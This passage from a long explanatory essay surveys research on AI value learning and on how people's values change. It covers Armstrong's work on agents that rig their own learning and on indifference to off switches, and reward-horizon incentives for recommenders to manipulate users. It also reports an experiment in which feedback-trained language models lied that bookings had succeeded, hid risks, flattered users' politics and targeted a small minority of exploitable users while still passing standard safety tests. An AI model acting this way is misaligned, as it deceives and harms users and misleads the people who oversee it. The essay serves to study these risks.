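The middle row of the table can still cause problems, even though the child can't make "banker" more likely. In a family where the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child's choice of parent decides the career. A chess example shows how an agent could exploit this. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward without changing which side it will play. The chance that its reward is for a white win is one half either way,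 so the process isn't riggable. But an agent that reverses the reward is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning. This is another case of Armstrong's problem of mixed facts and values, because the two rewards are equally likely overall but not once the agent knows which side it is playing.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove that, for any unriggable process, they can construct an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same behaviour. In the child's case, the construction needs strange reward functions. If both parents would say banker, the "correct" function becomes one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. A process can therefore be formally uninfluenceable and still serve a goal nobody intended, so designers also have to check that it learns about the right facts.

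In the simulation, the child was a robot on a small grid, with money one step to the north and a stethoscope one step to the south. Each step subtracted 0.1 from its score. In one version, the robot knew that both parents would say doctor. It avoided them and went straight for the money, because without an answer it stayed 50–50 between banker and doctor, which gave it an expected score of 4.9. Under the doctor's reward function, that route scores −0.1, while fetching the stethoscope scores 0.9. In another version, the robot knew that the mother would say banker, but it walked over to hear her say so before collecting the money. The four extra steps lowered its score from 9.9 to 9.5.

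The proposed solution is for the agent to learn from what would have happened without it. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about a reward function in an envelope. If the agent must maximise the function that someone wrote there an hour ago, it can't change that function. If it must maximise the one that will be there in an hour, it can write the function itself. If it must maximise the one that would have been there in an hour if nobody had switched it on, it can still put a message in the envelope, but it can't learn anything about its goal from that message. In the simulations, the researchers defined the correct career as the one the mother would name under a fixed default plan. The robot went directly to the right square whenever it knew what she would say.

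For values that change, this approach is close to the natural shifts rule. It removes the AI's incentive to persuade people into being easier to please, though it can still influence them as a side effect, as in Derek's case. The AI must also estimate how people would have developed in a world that never existed. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers need such a process if they want people to be able to correct the system as their values change.

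### Indifference

Armstrong's other approach lets the agent affect its own learning but removes any benefit from doing so. It began as a way to stop an AI from guarding its off switch. *Proper value learning through indifference* explains the idea in terms of a price. Suppose someone gives £10 a day to a malaria charity and thinks a donation to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. If you give £9 to the malaria charity for them, they can switch their £10 to Oxfam and lose nothing, because they value the two donations at 9 + 1 = 10, the same as before.

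Designers can pay an agent directly in utility. When the agent's goal changes from a utility function *u* to another, *v*, they replace *u* with

v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u)

The first added term subtracts the score the agent expects under *v* after the change. The second adds the score it would have expected under *u* if the change had never happened. Armstrong makes "never happened" precise by sending the signal for the change through a random event that has a tiny chance of permanently blocking it. The agent can then calculate what would happen if the signal were blocked, without holding any false beliefs.

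Suppose the assistant has served values A for two years and eight years remain. If it keeps serving A, it will keep the person in the country and expects 80 points. If its goal changes to B, it will move the person to town and expects 64. An agent that simply added up these scores would gain 16 points by blocking the change. With the extra terms, the change is worth 64 − 64 + 80, which is also 80, so blocking it gains nothing. If the designers had tripled every score under B, the sum would be 192 − 192 + 80, which is still 80, so the agent would have no reason to hasten the change either. Indifference therefore removes one effect of the arbitrary choice of scale.

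Armstrong proves that such an agent pursues *u* fully before the change and *v* fully after it. It gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change, or by steering towards one new goal instead of another. This takes away its reason to ask leading questions, as long as the answers affect only its goal.

The formula doesn't determine when the goal should change or what it should change to, so if the designers choose a bad update rule, the agent will follow it. A commenter on *Proper value learning through indifference* objected that the agent wouldn't resist a saboteur. The reply was that the compensation applies only to changes made in an approved way, such as through certain conversations with certain people, and that the agent would resist any others. This restriction helps, but the agent still has no reason to object if someone corrupts an approved conversation.

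An indifferent agent also has no reason to preserve the means of updating it. Armstrong notes that an AI that is indifferent to its off switch might dismantle the switch for parts. Because the agent plans as though its present goal will last, it will sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now, as the assistant did when it signed the ten-year lease. It won't seek out better values unless designers add a separate motive to learn. That motive would upset the balance, although Armstrong thinks designers could calculate by how much.

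For an assistant that serves people, the biggest gap in indifference is that it covers changes in the agent's goal but not changes in the person. Suppose the person in the country grows lonely and starts looking at flats in town before the assistant has updated. The assistant still scores outcomes by values A, so its score will fall if the person leaves, and it has a reason to talk them into staying. The compensation doesn't remove that reason, because the gain comes from the person staying in the country.

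### How planning further ahead affects influence

Carroll and colleagues say that an objective has an influence incentive if every best plan influences the person, compared with doing nothing.

The definition of an influence incentive includes side effects. Suppose an AI is rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible, and random actions happen to change people's values. The AI gains nothing from the change, but all of its best plans cause it, so the objective has an influence incentive. Earlier definitions based on cause and effect would exclude this case. Carroll and colleagues prefer the broader definition because they doubt that side effects are generally more benign than influence the AI benefits from.

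Their Theorem 1 gives conditions under which real-time scoring must create an incentive to influence the person. It assumes a finite number of states, two possible sets of values, and actions whose results are certain. The person's values change only if the AI takes a particular action, and the change is permanent. If the AI can achieve a higher long-run average score per step after the change than it ever could without it, every best plan will influence the person once the AI plans far enough ahead.

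The proof relies on influence having a one-time penalty and a permanent benefit. Suppose a person has values B and would keep them if left alone, so the town scores 8 every year. A year of relentless persuasion scores −22 but leaves them with values A for good, and the country then scores 10 a year. Over H years, leaving them alone scores 8H, and persuading them scores −22 + 10(H − 1), or 10H − 32. The two are equal at 16 years, and persuasion scores higher over any longer period. A smaller yearly gain or a more unpleasant campaign would only increase the number of years needed.

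The theorem doesn't predict how far ahead an AI must plan to have an incentive to change a person's values, and it doesn't imply one if the new values are harder to satisfy than the old ones. Its conditions are also stricter than necessary. Real-time scoring favoured influence even though Bob returned to his natural values whenever the AI stopped showing him conspiracy theories, and even though the person in the house example changed by chance. In practice, an AI that could produce many different sets of values would have this incentive if just one of them were easier to satisfy than the person's own.

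### Clickbait and short horizons

Even if planning far ahead encourages an AI to influence people's values, making it plan less far ahead can fail to prevent this. Carroll and colleagues' example of clickbait, which pleases trusting readers but leaves them disillusioned, shows why. For illustration, suppose a trusting reader scores clickbait at 12 and news at 10, while a disillusioned reader scores both at 2 and stays disillusioned. The table gives the best total score the feed can reach after each first choice.

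| Steps the AI plans for | Clickbait first | News first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 14 | 22 |
| 3 | 16 | 32 |

An AI that plans for only one step shows readers clickbait, which changes their values for the worse. If it plans for two or more steps, it accounts for losing their trust and starts with news. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

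The AI's behavior depends on how it plans as well as how far ahead it plans. If it plans for a period with a fixed end, it will show clickbait at the last step, when it no longer has a reason to protect trust. If it looks two steps ahead and makes a new plan after every step, it never reaches the last step of a plan, so it always shows news.

A longer horizon also gives the AI time to influence people in ways that a short one rules out. A feed optimized over a longer horizon might avoid clickbait but gradually build a habit that keeps people watching against their better judgement. Carroll and colleagues give this as a hypothetical, and say that nobody yet knows whether real recommender systems discover such strategies.

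The same kind of influence can even stop being worthwhile and start again as the horizon grows. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples, doing nothing scores 1 a step. Influence scores −10 for each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on. With a horizon of one step, the AI can't complete the influence. From two to five steps it can, but doing nothing scores more. From six to 15 steps influence is best, and from 16 onwards doing nothing is best again. They also built an example in which the best choice alternates forever between odd and even horizons, though they don't expect to meet one in practice. To prevent influence by choosing a horizon, a designer would need to know every kind of influence available and the horizons at which each is worthwhile.

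It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. Suppose a recommender chooses one video at a time, always picking the one with the highest predicted viewing time for the whole session. This looks short-sighted, but the predictions depend on which videos it will recommend later, and engineers keep retraining it on the results of its own choices. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this cycle gradually leads to the same behaviour as planning for the entire session. Real systems may not reach that point, because their predictions contain errors and their users change for other reasons.

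### Evidence that AI changes opinions and values

These incentives matter only if AI systems can influence people. The evidence that they can is much stronger for opinions than for values. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, AI systems changed people's opinions and a small part of the effect lasted for months, but a shift in reported value priorities had mostly disappeared by the next task.

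If values revert that quickly, the assistant in the house example would have to keep persuading the person. It would do worse than the town if each year's effort subtracted more than 3.25 points. But none of these experiments tested an assistant that lives with someone for years and can shape their routines and company as well as talk to them.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, separates influence on beliefs from influence on values. Its criteria for "reality distortion" include endorsing conspiracy theories, inventing statistics and leaving serious errors unchallenged. Its criteria for "value judgment distortion" include telling users what they should care about, and giving confident moral verdicts when the model could have helped users clarify their own values. The distinction is useful because correcting a false belief might reverse the first kind of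 influence but not the second. However, a model can tell users what to care about without changing what they care about, so a conversation can meet these criteria even if the user's values stayed the same.

### Training on user feedback

The thumbs-up experiment mentioned earlier tested whether ordinary training leads a model to use whatever influence it has. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the full results in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. They had it talk to users simulated by other language models, trained it on the conversations that those users had rated especially well or badly, and repeated the cycle. The conversations lasted one or two exchanges and covered personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics.

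Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training went on. In the booking conversations, the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. It also learned to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea. When users were unsure about a risky decision, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made them more likely to go ahead. In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with the view the user's question implied.

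These users were all easy to exploit, which is unrealistic for conversations about personal problems. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated that part of the experiment with a mixed population. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from details about their character and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original, presumably because the tests didn't include users who would trigger the behaviour.

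Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training examples. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Second, they used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. That often helped, but in the booking conversations the model switched from claiming false successes to talking users out of booking, a form of deception that is harder to detect.

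The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit weaknesses in feedback, at least in a simulation. It doesn't show how common those weaknesses are, because the researchers built them into the simulated users. Williams and colleagues reply that the problem could arise even if only a small minority of people had them, and the 2% result supports this. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family developed the same problems, so the result isn't limited to one small model.

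The model mostly learned to bias the evidence about what users wanted. Someone who gives a thumbs-up for a booking that doesn't exist still wants the ticket. Someone the model talks into a risky decision may have changed their mind about what to do without changing their values. The researchers didn't measure whether any simulated user's values changed. The results therefore support Armstrong's concern about manipulated learning more strongly than they support the worry that an AI will give people new values.

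Williams and colleagues also don't test Theorem 1. The manipulation appeared with horizons of one or two steps, which fits the clickbait example. When they tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They attribute this to their weak training method, and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for longer horizons improve.

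## Weighing a person's past, present and future values

Someone deciding whether to have a child, emigrate or change career may expect the choice to change what they value. They must then decide which values to choose by, and a value learner faces the same question. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) argues that people should choose on behalf of all their past, present and future selves by averaging what those selves value.

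One of his main examples is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She wants some freedom in her work and would find police work frustrating. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. If she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity more, and would then like police work better than she would have liked conservation.

### Looking for one set of values behind the change

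Perhaps Aneri's values only seem to change. Someone who likes lemon sorbet on Mondays and chocolate ice cream on Fridays wants to enjoy what they eat on both days. If a friend asks on Monday what to deliver on Friday, they should ask for chocolate. By the same reasoning, Aneri always wants to be in situations she approves of, and the job changes only which situations those are.

This account amounts to real-time scoring, since it scores each moment by how well it suits the person living through it. Pettigrew accepts it for ice cream but gives a case where it goes wrong. Chinara is thinking of writing a novel. While she works on it, she will badly want to have written one, though she won't care for the writing itself. Once she has finished, she will no longer care about having written it. She never gets something at the time she wants it, so on this account she shouldn't write the novel, yet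 it is surely reasonable for her to work towards something she values. The account also implies that Aneri should join the police however much her values would change, as long as the later ones are better satisfied. Her present values therefore get no special weight in deciding whether she keeps them.

People also have preferences about their own preferences, which may sometimes help decide which values to act on. Giang values only seriousness but wishes he valued frivolity a little more, so he has a reason to spend time with a friend who values it. But preferences about preferences can change too. A person who wants no children and is glad of it may become a parent who wants children and is glad of that. Appealing to a third level of preferences doesn't help, because those can also change. It is also unclear why the higher-level preference should take priority when the levels conflict, since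 Giang could resolve his conflict just as well by ceasing to wish he were different.

A third proposal is that one utility function is objectively correct and people's values are their best estimates of it. The calculation then has the same form as value learning with fixed values, where only one candidate utility function is right. A change in values becomes a change of opinion about which function is correct, and the present self can treat its future opinions as evidence.

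Some changes in values don't look like learning. Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that by retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children. If he expected to change his mind only because he would learn more, conservation of expected evidence would require him to move towards the later opinion now. Pettigrew thinks Fernando may reasonably keep his current opinion, since both opinions can be rational. His main objection to the proposal that value change is learning is that it requires too many objective facts about value. Most people would agree that the end of the world is worse than a scratched finger, but the proposal also requires a fact about whether physics is better than playing in a band, and by exactly how much.

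### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew therefore treats a person as a group whose members disagree. In slightly simplified notation, the value of an action *a* is

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × Σᵢ α(i, s) × U(i, s)

Here *s* is a possible course of events, including how the person's values develop in it. U(i, s) is the utility that the self at time *i* gives to everything that happens in *s*, and α(i, s) is that self's weight. For each *s*, the weights add up to 1.

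The formula uses only the present self's probabilities. All the selves are trying to find out the same facts, so the present self can treat the others' beliefs as evidence without being unfair to them. Values are different because, on this view, they aren't attempts to find a shared truth. If the formula left out one self's values, that self could complain of unfairness, just as a member of a family could if one person planned everyone's holiday to suit themselves.

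The house example shows how much depends on the weights. If initial scoring has weight w and real-time scoring has weight 1 − w, ten years in the country scores 76w + 45.0(1 − w) and ten years in town scores 52w + 67.5(1 − w). The country scores higher only if w is above about 0.48. If the person can also move once during the ten years, the best time to leave the country is after four years when the weights are equal, but after two years under real-time scoring alone.

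In Pettigrew's formula, each self scores the whole course of events, not just its own year. If the selves of the ten years share the weight 1 − w equally, this makes no difference to the score for a home kept throughout, because every year there is alike. But with w at zero, it lowers the score for spending two years in the country and then moving to town from 70.6 to 63.0, below the 67.5 for staying in town, because the later selves, who probably want company, also mark down the two quiet years. The move is worth making only if each self also wants the other years to suit whichever self is living through them. That is plausible if preferring quiet or company is a matter of taste, like preferring a flavour of ice cream, but less plausible if it is closer to a conviction.

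Averaging utilities requires much more information than combining rankings, but rankings leave out how strongly each self cares. Suppose three voters give option *a* scores of 10, 4 and 7 and option *b* scores of 1, 5 and 3, while a second group gives *a* 5, 1 and 6 and *b* 4, 10 and 4. The rankings are the same in both groups, since the first and third voters prefer *a* and the second prefers *b*. But *a* has the higher average in the first group, 7 to 3, and *b* has the higher average in the second, 6 to 4. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow also shows that no method of combining rankings can meet three conditions he thought reasonable. Pettigrew rejects one of those conditions for this problem, so his case for averaging rests mainly on the information about strength that rankings leave out.

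He also prefers averaging utilities to averaging expected utilities, because people can agree on a plan for incompatible reasons. Suppose Maura and Noni are considering a film. Maura would score it 3 if it is a biography and −5 if it is a political drama, and Noni's scores are the reverse. Each is 75% sure that it is the kind they like, so each expects a utility of 1, compared with 0 for staying at home. But the average of their utilities is −1 whichever kind of film it is.

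The advice in this example has a weakness, because it depends on how the pair describe the outcome. They should go if they describe it only as "seeing the film", which they both score 1, but stay at home if they describe it as one kind or the other. Pettigrew's own method can reverse its advice in the same way when someone describes a decision in more detail. His remedy is to describe outcomes so fully that no further detail would matter to any past, present or possible future self. This restores a single answer in principle, but few people could list everything they might ever come to care about.

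### Putting the selves on one scale

Averaging the values a person holds at different times, like averaging values A and B in the house example, requires a common scale. Someone has to choose one zero point and one unit for all of them, much like converting Fahrenheit readings to Celsius before averaging them with other Celsius readings.

A simple way to compare the values of a person's past, present and future selves is to set each self's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. But then a person could raise the utility of a lemon ice cream just by imagining a new worst outcome, which would move the ice cream up the scale. Another method is to look for two outcomes whose value to the person has not changed. Aneri may say that she likes chocolate and vanilla ice cream as much as ever. But a full description of any outcome includes her job, and she now values every outcome with that job in it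 differently.

Pettigrew instead compares differences in utility. Suppose Aneri's present self assigns a utility of 1 to being a police officer who eats vanilla ice cream, and 2 to being a police officer who eats chocolate. Later, she judges that her utility for the chocolate outcome has risen by as much as the earlier difference between the two outcomes. Her later self's utility for it is then 3. A second comparison of this kind fixes her later self's whole scale.

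He thinks this is reasonable to ask of people, since they only have to compare differences, not judge how strong a desire is in absolute terms. But Aneri needs to make the comparison before she joins the police, and she can make it from memory only afterwards. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't imagine how they will see things after an experience such as parenthood has transformed them. Aneri could ask serving officers how their values changed, but she would have to assume that hers would change in the same way.

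When a choice determines which later selves there will be, the zero point of each self's scores matters as well as the unit. If a group's membership is fixed, adding the same number to all of one member's scores raises every option equally and changes no decision. In the earlier example, however, a lonely year in the country leaves the person wanting company, and only the country produces that self. Real-time scoring gave the country 28 and the town 40. Adding 2 to every score under the company-loving values changes nothing about what a person with those values would choose, but it raises the country to 46, above the town. The decision therefore depends on whether the lonely self's life is good or bad in absolute terms, and not only on what that self prefers.

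### Setting the weights

Pettigrew finds very few rational limits on the weights, and thinks the limits that exist are closer to moral ones. A short statement of his view, Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), compares the present self to someone who holds power for a collective and will soon hand it on. On this view, the present self must give future selves some weight because its decisions affect them, but it may favour itself somewhat.

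He doesn't require equal weights, though they might seem the fair default. To see why, suppose Aneri's past and present selves value police work at 2 and conservation work at 6. If she becomes a police officer, her later self will value that life at 18. If she goes into conservation, her values won't change. With one past, one present and one future self weighted equally, police work averages 7.3 and conservation 6, so she should join the police. The same result follows whenever her later self's weight exceeds one quarter.

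The same numbers could describe someone in an oppressive society who can either work to make it less oppressive or learn to approve of it. Equal weights would favour learning to approve. A rule's designers could exclude values that nobody should hold, but even in milder cases, people think less of someone who drops their values for ones that are easier to satisfy.

Pettigrew's alternative comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that people have reason to care more about the selves to whom they are more closely connected. Shared memories, beliefs, experiences and values all connect selves. In Parfit's example, a young Russian socialist signs away his future estates to the peasants and makes his wife promise never to cancel the gift, even if he later asks her to. He becomes conservative with age and does ask. Parfit thinks she should refuse, because the older man cannot release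 her from a promise she made to someone so different.

Weighting by shared values would let Fernando bind himself to the gift to charity. It is also meant to stop his retired self from winning just by wanting the money more, because a more extreme self is further from his present values and gets less weight. Pettigrew says that the lower weight balances the stronger desire, but that depends on how fast the weight falls. Suppose the present self prefers the gift by 4 points and the retired self opposes it by 4, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The gift wins by 2.4 to 1.6. If the retired self's opposition rises to 20 and its weight only halves to 0.2, leaving 0.8 for the present self, the gift loses by 4 to 3.2.

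A steeper fall in weight would fix this, but the more closely the weights follow agreement with present values, the closer the method comes to initial scoring, and the less it allows people to be guided by values they don't yet hold.

### Debts to past selves

Past values raise a different question, since nothing a person does now can please their earlier selves. Parfit asked whether his youthful wish to write poems gave him a reason to write them after he had lost it. The wish had not been conditional on his continuing to have it. The moral philosopher Richard Hare asked the same about his boyhood ambition to drive trains. Another philosopher, Richard Brandt, thought it would be strange to base a decision on what one wanted ten years ago.

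Pettigrew defends giving past values some weight, but he doesn't rely on the most obvious example, in which a lifelong atheist, terrified on his deathbed, wants to call a priest. Many people feel that the atheist should stay true to the values he lived by. Pettigrew replies that the atheist's values probably haven't changed. He is tempted to act against them, so his present values already count against calling the priest.

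Pettigrew's own example is Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician. She gave up evenings with friends to practise, and also to study, because she would need another way to earn a living. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and became devoted to physics. She now has offers from a band and a university. She has the university offer because of her past selves' sacrifices, but she has dropped their main project. Pettigrew compares her with a woman whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped she would go to university. It seems reasonable for the granddaughter to take that hope into account, and he argues that she may even be obliged to. By analogy, Blandine owes her past selves' values some weight, and she owes them more if those selves gave up more.

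Such a rule could invite manipulation, for example by people who do favours to create a debt. Pettigrew replies that a sacrifice creates a debt only if the person neither expected a return nor acted with an aim that would have brought one. The grandmother made a sacrifice if she wanted her granddaughter to have the choice of going to university, but only an investment if she wanted her to go.

The comparison is imperfect because the grandmother held her values until she died, whereas Blandine abandoned hers. Pettigrew answers that Blandine's past selves never abandoned their values, but ceased to exist while still holding them, and a new self took over. This is convincing only to someone who already thinks of a person as a series of selves. If Blandine is instead one person who changed her mind, she made the sacrifices herself and can release herself from the obligation they created.

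### Values lost through dementia

Changing one's mind is different from losing a value, and families of people with dementia have to tell the two apart. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) describes Mr. Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease and is fairly content in a care home. He doesn't mind walking around half undressed or having almost no privacy, but he used to think modesty and privacy were essential to a dignified life. Ms. Bell, who also has dementia, takes joy in giving away heirlooms she once wanted to keep in the family. Franklin-Hall asks whether their former values still affect what is good for them, leaving aside the interests of relatives and any right to decide for oneself.

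On one view, a value can't matter to a person's interests once they can no longer care about it. On another, only a person's present outlook counts until they lose a certain capacity, and after that their former values count instead. Supporters of the second view disagree about which capacity this is. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin says it is the ability to have a view of one's life as a whole. Agnieszka Jaworska, who also works on dementia, first said it was the ability to value things and later said it was only the ability to care about them. Ms. Bell still cares about making others happy, so by Jaworska's test only her present outlook counts.

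Franklin-Hall objects that neither writer explains why former values should count for nothing until that point and then suddenly become decisive. He proposes assessing each value separately. If a person can still understand what they used to value and why, but no longer values it, they have revised that value and it stops counting. If they have lost that understanding, the old value remains their last real judgment about it and can count alongside the simpler things they care about now. Mr. Amato's wish for privacy may still bear on his interests even though he also enjoys the company and group activities.

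This test gives nearly the opposite results from Pettigrew's. Blandine can presumably still explain why music mattered to her, so by this test she has revised that value and it no longer counts. Mr. Amato shares fewer memories and values with his earlier self than Blandine does with hers, so weighting by connection would give his old wish for privacy little weight unless he also owed that self a debt.

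The two approaches can be combined, since Franklin-Hall allows that a former value may matter less when the person has less connection with the self who held it. His test would determine whether a former value counts, and the degree of connection would determine how much. The test is still hard to apply. When Ms. Bell's daughter reminds her what the heirlooms used to mean, she makes a joke and changes the subject. She may have forgotten why she cared or decided that it no longer matters.

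### Plans that later selves undo

If people give extra weight to their present self, the weights shift as each later self becomes the present one, and they may pay to reverse their own decisions. Suppose someone will move house in five years. They could reserve a town house for free, but they love quiet, so they pay a fee to reserve a country house instead. By the fourth year they want company, so they pay a second fee to switch to the town house they could have had for free.

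The philosopher Arif Ahmed objects to Parfit's argument that weaker connections between present and future selves can justify caring less about the distant future. These connections fade quickly at first and then slowly, since a person forgets most of the last hour's details within a day but keeps a few memories and traits for decades. Someone who discounts the future at matching rates might prefer one block of chocolate today to two tomorrow, yet prefer two blocks in 366 days to one in 365. If they still discount this way in a year, they will reverse the second preference, and a trader could profit from the reversal. Ahmed concludes that such discounting is irrational.

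Pettigrew questions whether a person must discount in the same way every day, because someone may feel closer to tomorrow's self on the day their child is born than on an ordinary day. But he accepts that some people who follow Parfit's advice, and many who follow his own, would be open to this kind of loss. Using fixed, equal weights would prevent it, but would bring back the objection about learning to approve of oppression. It would also require people to choose on behalf of remote selves they hardly recognise as themselves.

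His main reply is that being open to a loss does not make a person irrational. Suppose someone prefers the musical *Hamilton* in the morning and *In the Heights* in the afternoon. A friend with tickets could charge them for switching each way. If they had preferred *In the Heights* all day, they would have avoided the fees. But if the friend had offered a single choice in the morning, that steady preference would have led them to choose the show that was worse by their actual morning values. No fixed set of preferences does better than their changing ones in every situation, judged by both their morning and afternoon values.

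This is a good defence of having preferences that change, but it is less helpful to someone who can see both offers coming. The earlier self, who loves quiet, and the later self, who loves company, would both rather have the town house with no fees than with two. A person choosing for both should therefore not pay the first fee if they expect to pay the second. They can do this without changing any of the weights, by treating their later choices as facts to plan around.

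### How selves differ from other people

Much of Pettigrew's theory comes from work on how groups should decide, and some problems get easier when the group consists of one person's past, present and future selves. Voters can influence a result by misreporting their preferences, but a self can't, because the formula uses what it actually values. The present self might still cultivate a dislike of some option to influence the average, though Pettigrew doubts that people have that much control over what they like.

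Weighing these values differs from an ordinary vote because the decision can determine who the voters are. Aneri's conformist self exists only if she joins the police. The philosopher Krister Bykvist, whose paper *Prudence for Changing Selves* inspired Pettigrew's title, describes someone deciding whether to marry who knows that they will prefer the alternative either way. Suppose they are indifferent now, but if married, they would give marriage 6 and single life 8, and if single, they would give marriage 5 and single life 3. Pettigrew's formula ignores how a self would score a life it doesn't get, so it compares only the 6 with the 3 and recommends marriage. This makes the formula less restrictive than ParetoUD, the rule that a plan must be acceptable to every set of values the person could come to hold.

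For the same reason, "I'll be glad I did it" is a poor argument. Deborah wants a child but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. She will love whichever child she has and be glad of her choice. Because her later selves would be equally satisfied with their lives either way, their satisfaction doesn't favour either choice, and her present preference for waiting decides the matter.

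The same difficulty can arise for groups of people when a decision affects who will be born. Hibbard avoided it by counting only the people alive at the start. A person can't do the same without ignoring all their future selves. They also have to decide whether a life with more selves is better. A life of 40 years at a utility of 9 has a higher average utility than one of 80 years at 8, but a much lower total. Pettigrew assumes that every possible future contains the same number of selves, and acknowledges that a complete theory would have to drop this assumption.

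## Forecasting future values and deciding which changes count

A calculation that gives weight to future values, as Pettigrew's average of selves does, needs a forecast of what the person will value at each later date. It also needs a judgement about which changes deserve weight, because an accurate forecast includes values the person might acquire through addiction or manipulation. So far, the house example has used an assumed forecast, in which the person starts with a 0.7 probability of having values A (mainly quiet), and each year someone with values A has a 20% chance of switching permanently to values B (mainly company). It has also given full weight to every change.

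### Asking people to predict themselves

The simplest way to get a forecast is to ask the person. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, review evidence that people usually foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how far. They call this projection bias and model it as

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

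Here c is what the person will consume or experience, s′ is the present state of their tastes, and s is the later state. The true later utility is u(c, s), and ũ is the person's prediction of it. The strength of the bias, α, ranges from 0, where the prediction is accurate, to 1, where the person expects their tastes to stay exactly as they are.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, who asked office workers to choose a snack to receive in a week. Some workers chose late in the afternoon, when they were hungry, and others just after lunch. The snack would also arrive at one of those two times. The table shows the share who chose an unhealthy snack.

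| | Will be hungry at delivery | Will be full at delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

If 78% and 26% reflect the true tastes of hungry and full people, hungry workers who expected to be full would have chosen unhealthy snacks 26% of the time had they predicted their tastes correctly. They chose them 42% of the time, which is 16 points closer to their present taste. The gap between the two tastes is 52 points, so this suggests an α of about 0.3. The same calculation gives about 0.4 for full workers who expected to be hungry. These figures are rough because the model concerns utilities, not shares of people.

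Suppose someone with values A will certainly have values B in year six, and α is 0.4. The country scores 10 a year under values A and 2 under values B, while the town scores 4 and 8. The person predicts that in year six the country will score 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 and the town 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4. They correctly predict that they will prefer the town, but they expect a difference of 1.2 points instead of 6, so they would refuse to move there if moving subtracted 2 points a year. If α were above 0.5, they would expect to prefer the country.

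An assistant that knew α could undo the bias by calculating (ũ − α × u(c, s′)) / (1 − α), which gives (5.2 − 4) / 0.6 = 2 for the country. But α probably varies. Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that a single value is generally too restrictive, because it implies that someone who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine predicts both states equally badly. They also mention a possible exception that is relevant to choosing between town and country. People seem to expect to get used to noise, but tend to find it more and more irritating.

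Projection bias also makes commitments poor evidence of lasting values. If people can buy something on any day but can't easily return it, they tend to buy it on a day when they want it more than usual. For example, if an assistant offered a city dweller a ten-year lease on a house in the country every week, they would probably sign it after a noisy weekend.

### The end-of-history studies

Most of that evidence concerns hunger, possessions and health. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) tested whether people also underestimate changes in their values. They recruited 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 through the website of a French television show and asked them to rate the importance of ten basic values. Some then rated the values as they would have ten years earlier, and the others as they expected to ten years later.

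The researchers compared the predictions of people at each age with the recollections of people ten years older, such as 18-year-olds with 28-year-olds. The younger group generally predicted less change than the older group remembered. The gap was smaller among older participants but still present in those over 50. A study of 7,130 people's preferences, such as their favourite music, found the same pattern. A study of 7,519 people's personalities also found a gap, but it was about the same size at every age.

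A smaller study of 170 people measured the error in dollars. Some participants said they would pay an average of $129 today to see their current favourite band in ten years. Others said they would pay an average of only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago play in the coming week.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the studies relied on people's memories instead of measuring actual change. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to address this with an American survey that measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. The similarity between the two measurements was 0.52, where 1 means no change. For the French participants, the figure was 0.51 based on their recollections and 0.65 based on their predictions, which suggests that people remembered past change roughly correctly but underestimated future change. But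 the two groups answered different questionnaires, and the comparison covers personality, not values.

The same American survey asked people to predict their life satisfaction. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, concluded that most people either predicted accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, replied that this analysis had averaged across people, so some people's rises cancelled out others' falls. When they analysed individuals, they found that satisfaction changed more than people had predicted, most clearly between the early forties and early seventies.

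The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different objection, Berreby reports, which is that someone can expect to change a lot without being able to say how. Suppose a person rates the importance of company at 5 and has an even chance of rating it 3 or 7 in ten years. Their best single prediction is 5, which the researchers would record as no change, although the rating is certain to change by two points. The 2020 reanalysis has the same weakness, because it compares the size of predicted changes with the size of actual ones. Noise in the ratings would further widen the gap between predicted and actual change.

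One of the 2013 studies avoids this problem by asking 1,163 people only how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". They still predicted less change than older people remembered, though this result again depends on memory.

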